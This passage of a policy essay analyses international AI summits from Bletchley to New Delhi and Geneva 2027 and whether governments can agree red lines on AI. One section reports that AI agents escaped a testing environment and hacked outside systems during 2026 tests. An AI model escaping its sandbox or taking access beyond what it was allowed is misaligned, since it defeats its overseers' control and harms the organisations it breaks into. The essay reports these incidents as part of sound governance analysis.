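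There were good reasons for this. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country with overstretched hospitals and schools may gain more from a cheap system in its own language than from another debate about the largest models. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts that African countries are now trying out because they share the common-law tradition and it needs few resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to spread such cases, although Singh and colleagues warn that it needs permanent staff and money, and suggest that it also record failures.

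India also wanted more people to take part. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it. Brookings put attendance at 300,000, and other estimates go up to 600,000. Twelve African countries and thirteen from Latin America and the Caribbean are among the endorsers.

The Indian government gave safety some attention. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), an official account of the session with Teo and Deo, opens by observing that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. It calls for developing economies to shape safety standards "rather than remain rule-takers".

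There is a strong argument for giving poorer countries a say in limits on AI, because they have almost no influence over an American or Chinese developer and an international red line would bind that developer on their behalf. In the declaration, however, governments discussed access to AI and still left developers and their home governments to decide what may be built.

### How observers judged the summit

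Singh and colleagues think the summit showed that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology conversation and win broad support for them. They expect the new direction to be "difficult to walk back". Carnegie India was a partner of the working group on economic growth and helped with the Global AI Impact Commons, so it had a stake in the result. One essay in the collection argues that governments now need to negotiate and test an international mechanism for dealing with the risks.

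Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It found the American endorsement notable because the Trump administration had withdrawn from several international bodies, and saw it as a possible sign that the administration will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Brookings also thought that safety "still played a part", citing the panels on testing and the declaration's reference to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". The panels are much stronger evidence, because governments attached no standard to the declaration's words.

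Casovan (2026), who heads a professional body's AI programme, wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that she was pleasantly surprised by the emphasis on cooperation and shared tools, which "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley. She may be right about the mood in the sessions, but at Bletchley governments signed a text that mentioned catastrophic harm.

Human rights groups criticised the summit most harshly. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) called on states to "adopt binding guardrails that draw clear prohibitions" around technologies incompatible with human rights. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions among Amnesty's examples. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, accused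 the summit of promoting fast deployment while "deliberately eluding the question of limits, responsibilities and remedies".

The New Delhi declaration included neither Amnesty's prohibitions nor the scientists' red lines. Amnesty's prohibitions are red lines on use and would bind governments first, including some at the summit, while the scientists' red lines on replication or weapons would mainly bind developers. A government that wants to keep its facial recognition cameras might still accept a ban on self-replicating systems, so either group's demands could succeed without the other's.

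Critics also objected to who had access. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) cites an account of technology executives meeting heads of state behind closed doors while civil society groups stayed outside. These groups could hold a panel on red lines at the main venue, but companies had a better chance of talking to the people who could adopt them.

### Did leaving limits out buy the endorsements?

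The Asia Group thinks the declaration's non-binding form "lowered barriers" for countries to join, which must be at least partly true. But leaving out limits was not enough on its own to get countries to sign. The Paris statement also set no limits, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

Unlike the Paris text, the New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations or contain the words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment". Those four subjects had reportedly bothered the American government in Paris. Governments did promise in New Delhi to respect "national sovereignty". Britain had complained that the Paris text did too little on national security, and the new one has a vague passage on security. No public record of the negotiations shows that the drafters made these choices to win over Washington and London, but the choices closely match the two governments'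 concerns.

Brazil's government argued in the leaders' plenary that only the UN could govern AI inclusively, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. Dias cites a report that President Lula was reluctant to sign a text without the UN in it, but Brazil endorsed it anyway. A long list of endorsers can therefore include governments that did not get what they wanted.

The United States would almost certainly not have endorsed the declaration if it had included an international red line. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI", and a shared prohibition with outside enforcement is a clear example of that.

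Naming a danger in the declaration would probably have lost India far fewer endorsers, and it could perhaps have kept nearly all of them. The United States and China had both signed a text on catastrophic harm at Bletchley, although the United States had a different president then. Singh and colleagues point out that the American institute that dropped "safety" from its name still tests models for cyber and biological threats. Washington would therefore have struggled to explain objecting to one sentence about them.

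Nothing in the public record supports the other implication of "bought", that somebody proposed a limit and gave it up in exchange for signatures. The draft of 10 February contains no limit, and no government is known to have asked for one. More likely, the hosts never planned to include one and the other governments did not press them.

### The five questions

1. Does the text name the risk? No. Governments mentioned "potential security aspects" of AI without saying what they were.
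2. Does it promise a limit? No. They recognised the importance of voluntary measures by industry and of suitable policies, but did not undertake to set any limit.
3. Does it state the limit? No.
4. Does it oblige anyone to keep the limit? No. The separate company commitments concern usage data and languages.
5. Does it provide for checking? No. The Trusted AI Commons may give evaluators better tools, but using them is voluntary and there is no agreed limit to test against.

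## Whether the summits can adopt red lines

Governments adopted no red lines at the first four summits and never produced the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The summits might still adopt a limit under a host who wants one, or such loose, voluntary meetings may be unable to adopt one under any host. The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027, and by then governments will have several other forums for discussing red lines.

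### The argument for the series

Velasco and colleagues made the fullest case for the summits. They wrote their memo before the Paris summit, although it appeared on a preprint server only in 2026, so their praise covers only Bletchley and Seoul. They were not arguing for red lines in particular, but their case, applied to red lines, has four premises.

1. The summits bring together the states and companies whose agreement a limit would need.
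2. The summits recur, so participants expect to answer for earlier promises.
3. The series has few formal rules, so governments can agree quickly.
4. Voluntary texts can later become binding rules.

The United States and China both endorsed the main declarations at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and the leading developers attended too. Few other forums include both countries and the developers. When Velasco and colleagues wrote, for example, the network of AI safety institutes included nine countries and the EU's AI Office, but not China. They warned that China might feel excluded if the summits relied too heavily on the network.

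But a government can attend and still refuse a limit. China took part in the Seoul meetings but didn't sign the ministers' text, and in New Delhi the American delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment by the British think tank Chatham House, calls a global agreement without these two countries a "non-starter". This is a serious objection to any worldwide red line, but it applies equally to the UN or the G20, so it doesn't count against the summits in particular.

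Chatham House also objected that the New Delhi summit was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". That is mostly a complaint about how recent hosts have run the summits. Britain kept Bletchley small, and Switzerland could do the same with its summit.

Velasco and colleagues thought that regular summits kept participants accountable and strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. The Seoul deadline for companies is good evidence for this, since many more of them published safety frameworks around that time. The ministers' promise of thresholds had nearly the same deadline, but nobody at the Paris summit was responsible for asking about it. The summit format is at fault here, because each host starts again and is not bound by promises made under the previous one.

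The summits are also getting further apart. Six and a half months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva is sixteen months. A company that revises its safety policy as often as Anthropic does can now rewrite its promises several times before the next summit.

Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at their first meeting. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have been far slower. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that governments met in Geneva in November and gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger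 language. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

The comparison makes the summits look better than they should, because governments there agreed quickly on texts that required very little of them. A red line would require some of them to give up a good deal. Any government can keep one out of a declaration, and nobody at a summit has the time or the mandate to negotiate concessions in return for something else. This weakness of the format is, in my judgement, the most important one for red lines.

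The summits' voluntary texts have influenced law. Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice built on commitments from the early summits, and California and New York have since written rules about company safety frameworks. But none of these rules sets a maximum level of risk, and the Seoul texts had none for lawmakers to copy. Governments decided what went into those texts, so a different host could address this gap. The gap is also a reason for summits to try to adopt red lines, since even a red line with no legal force would give lawmakers wording to start from.

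### Reforms within the series

Velasco and colleagues proposed several changes, and the later summits give some idea of what each would have done.

Their first proposal was to split the summit into two tracks. A core group of states would handle the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies as members or observers. A wider group would discuss AI's benefits to the public. Political declarations would concentrate on the first track. The provisional list for the core group has fifteen countries and the European Union, all of which except China had signed the ministers' promise in Seoul.

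In Paris, the core group would have had its own meeting and its own text, and it would have been hard to leave the thresholds out. In New Delhi, India could have kept its seven themes on the second track. The United States could still have blocked a red line on the first track, but it would have had to refuse a particular proposal openly, whereas no government had to refuse anything under the actual arrangements.

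The drawback is that few countries would decide. The provisional list has no African or Latin American member and leaves out Norway and Finland, which started the main diplomatic initiative of September 2026. Switzerland is missing too. Under the memo's rules, only core members could bid to host, so Switzerland could not have offered Geneva, even though the memo recommends neutral venues.

The second proposal was a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together and keep a roadmap covering several years. For Paris, South Korea, perhaps joined by Britain, its partner in 2024, would have planned with France and India and could have insisted on an agenda item for the thresholds. For New Delhi, however, the three hosts would have been France, India and Switzerland, and the first two had shown little interest in the subject. A troika carries over recent hosts' priorities,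 including their decisions to leave subjects out. The current host would also keep the final say over its own summit's results.

The third proposal, a small permanent staff working alongside the host's team, fits the evidence best, since the threshold promise seems to have lapsed mainly because nobody was responsible for it. Even three or four people could have asked the 27 governments for drafts, circulated a first version and reported to the Paris summit on what was missing. They could also have kept an official list of the companies that missed their own deadline, a job that was left to METR and other outsiders. Velasco and colleagues also suggested meetings of ministers and technical experts between summits, and governments could have brought their drafts to one in late 2024.

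These reforms would mainly stop a proposal from disappearing without a decision, as happened to the thresholds. None of them would make a government accept a prohibition it dislikes. Velasco and colleagues admit that political will matters more than any particular design, and that a host may lose interest if the rules leave it too little freedom.

### Smaller meetings and a coalition of middle powers

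Chatham House doubts that a large summit will produce solutions. It recommends that experts or regional groups work them out in smaller meetings, such as the civil society meetings on red lines, and that supporters later take the results to the large summits. Scientists can build trust between rival countries by keeping politics out of the discussion, and states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could champion the results.

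Scientists had already tried the first half of this plan in their dialogues, when they drew up the Beijing red lines. No government carried out the second half by taking the list to a summit and defending it there. Smaller meetings would therefore have changed little between 2024 and early 2026 unless one had included a government willing to do so.

A coalition of middle powers, states that have some influence but are not superpowers, might supply such a government. In *The AI Governance Void* (2026), the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital asks campaigners to concentrate on a few goals achievable within two years. It suggests red lines for certain AI capabilities and uses, transparency guidelines, and standard ways of reporting incidents. It lists the Swiss summit as a possible venue, along with the OECD, the G7, the technical standards bodies and the UN's Global Dialogue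 on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

GPD argues for urgency by citing a dispute that broke out soon after the New Delhi summit. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The American government cut ties with the company and designated it a national security risk. Anthropic was in effect defending two red lines on use, but it had no international rule to point to. An agreed red line might not have changed the outcome, but the dispute would have been about a government's obligations rather than one supplier's terms.

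In Paris, a coalition could have brought up the thresholds when neither host did. Its weakness is that most of the companies a red line would restrain are American or Chinese. The scientists in Beijing proposed a remedy, making market access depend on compliance. A group that included the European Union, Japan and Canada would have a market that no large developer could easily give up. None of the coalition texts of 2026 contains a threat to withhold access to that market.

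Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based rights group, objects to searching for a forum at all. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he told the Swiss financial site cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. He is right about the delay, and governments could enforce these laws without waiting for a summit. But hacking laws mostly apply after a system has broken into something, and the scientists wanted developers to prove beforehand that it would not.

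### What the events of 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes these events as the background to a joint statement leaders issued on 21 September.

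The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started the initiative behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which lists leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents, but did not call for a slowdown. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

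That last phrase brings thresholds back into a text signed by heads of government. Nine of the 20 states had promised in Seoul to identify thresholds, but in this text they neither set one nor said who should. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the technical levels. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but would not necessarily bring a halt. Of the three items GPD had wanted on a short agenda, the leaders took up transparency and incident reporting but not red lines. The United States, China and all four past summit hosts were not on the original list.

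Two of those hosts, France and Britain, joined the next initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on it. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and names nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, and noted that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

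Macron had also hosted the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments did not mention weapons or loss of control. In November 2026 the signatories named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The promise covers unreleased models, which the Seoul ministers' frameworks apparently did not. It doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded, so it falls short of the shutdown that the scientists had asked for at Ditchley Park.

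The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is firmer than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, but its effect on companies depends on the standards, and a country without any would have nothing to enforce. Stanciuc found "no shared risk limits" in the text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement had no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, whereas a red line would need them to take the same approach. The signatories cited the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not cite the ministers' promise, although five of the nine governments had made that promise.

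The two leading AI powers have moved less, and mostly outside these groups. On 29 September President Trump and six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Like the Seoul commitments, it is voluntary. American and Chinese officials had pledged further talks on AI safety a few days before their presidents met in September, according to The Straits Times. After that meeting the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue, Axios reported. An agreement between the two countries would matter more than any declaration by the other states, but a channel for incidents sets no limits. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting, suggests how far apart they were before the autumn.

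Summits also still have commercial aims. EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin after the agent incidents. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* described catching up with the United States and China as the top item on the agenda, with guardrails among the other problems.

So the incidents partly changed governments' positions. Many governments are now willing to name severe risks, ask for outside testing and talk about capability thresholds, none of which they did in New Delhi in February. There is little sign that they are more willing to forbid anything. The change also supports the view that hosts matter a great deal, because in 21 months France went from avoiding these dangers to convening a meeting about them, without any reform of the format.

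### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. As of 24 November, they appear not to have announced one, and none of that autumn's meetings was on course to produce one. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. But Türk can only urge governments to act. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped prepare the Global Call, said that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement.

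The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, called a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for late November, the last large meeting before the deadline. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that about 150 people were expected, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres proposed a framework to help countries build their own safety institutions, which his envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described as neither a treaty nor a regulation. By then, 32 states had joined the Finnish and Norwegian call, and 17 had endorsed the Paris one.

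Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) appeared on 24 November. Even if governments do as Guterres asks, they will finish about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and "safeguards" need not include any prohibition. He had also wanted negotiations on an autonomous weapons agreement to begin in 2026, but governments declined on 21 November. More than a decade of preparation had gone into those talks, so the fifteen months the Global Call allowed were probably never enough for a binding agreement.

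### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a particle physicist and former director of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported in August that the government had settled the broad outlines of the summit. No later announcement seems to have put thresholds or red lines on the agenda.

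There are some reasons for hope. Switzerland signed the ministers' promise in Seoul, and its diplomat on the red lines panel in New Delhi wanted principles turned into enforceable mechanisms. The country is a neutral venue, and Gianotti comes from an institution where scientists from rival countries have long worked together. But Switzerland was not among the first signatories of either the September call or the Paris Call. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that at the UN dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said AI governance must put people at the centre and asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. Both remarks are compatible with a summit with or without red lines.

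The Geneva summit will also have competition from other forums. Britain wants AI to be a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reports, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). These forums could prepare a text for Geneva, much as Chatham House recommends, or give governments a reason to discuss the subject elsewhere.

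The Geneva summit looks unlikely to adopt a full red line while the United States rejects global governance of AI. A few interim capability thresholds are more plausible. The September call assumes that such thresholds will exist, and by June the Seoul proposals will be 28 months overdue. Officials tend to settle a declaration before the summit opens, as they did for New Delhi, so a government that wants thresholds in the Geneva text would need to circulate a draft by the spring. If no government has done so, speeches at the summit are unlikely to make much difference.
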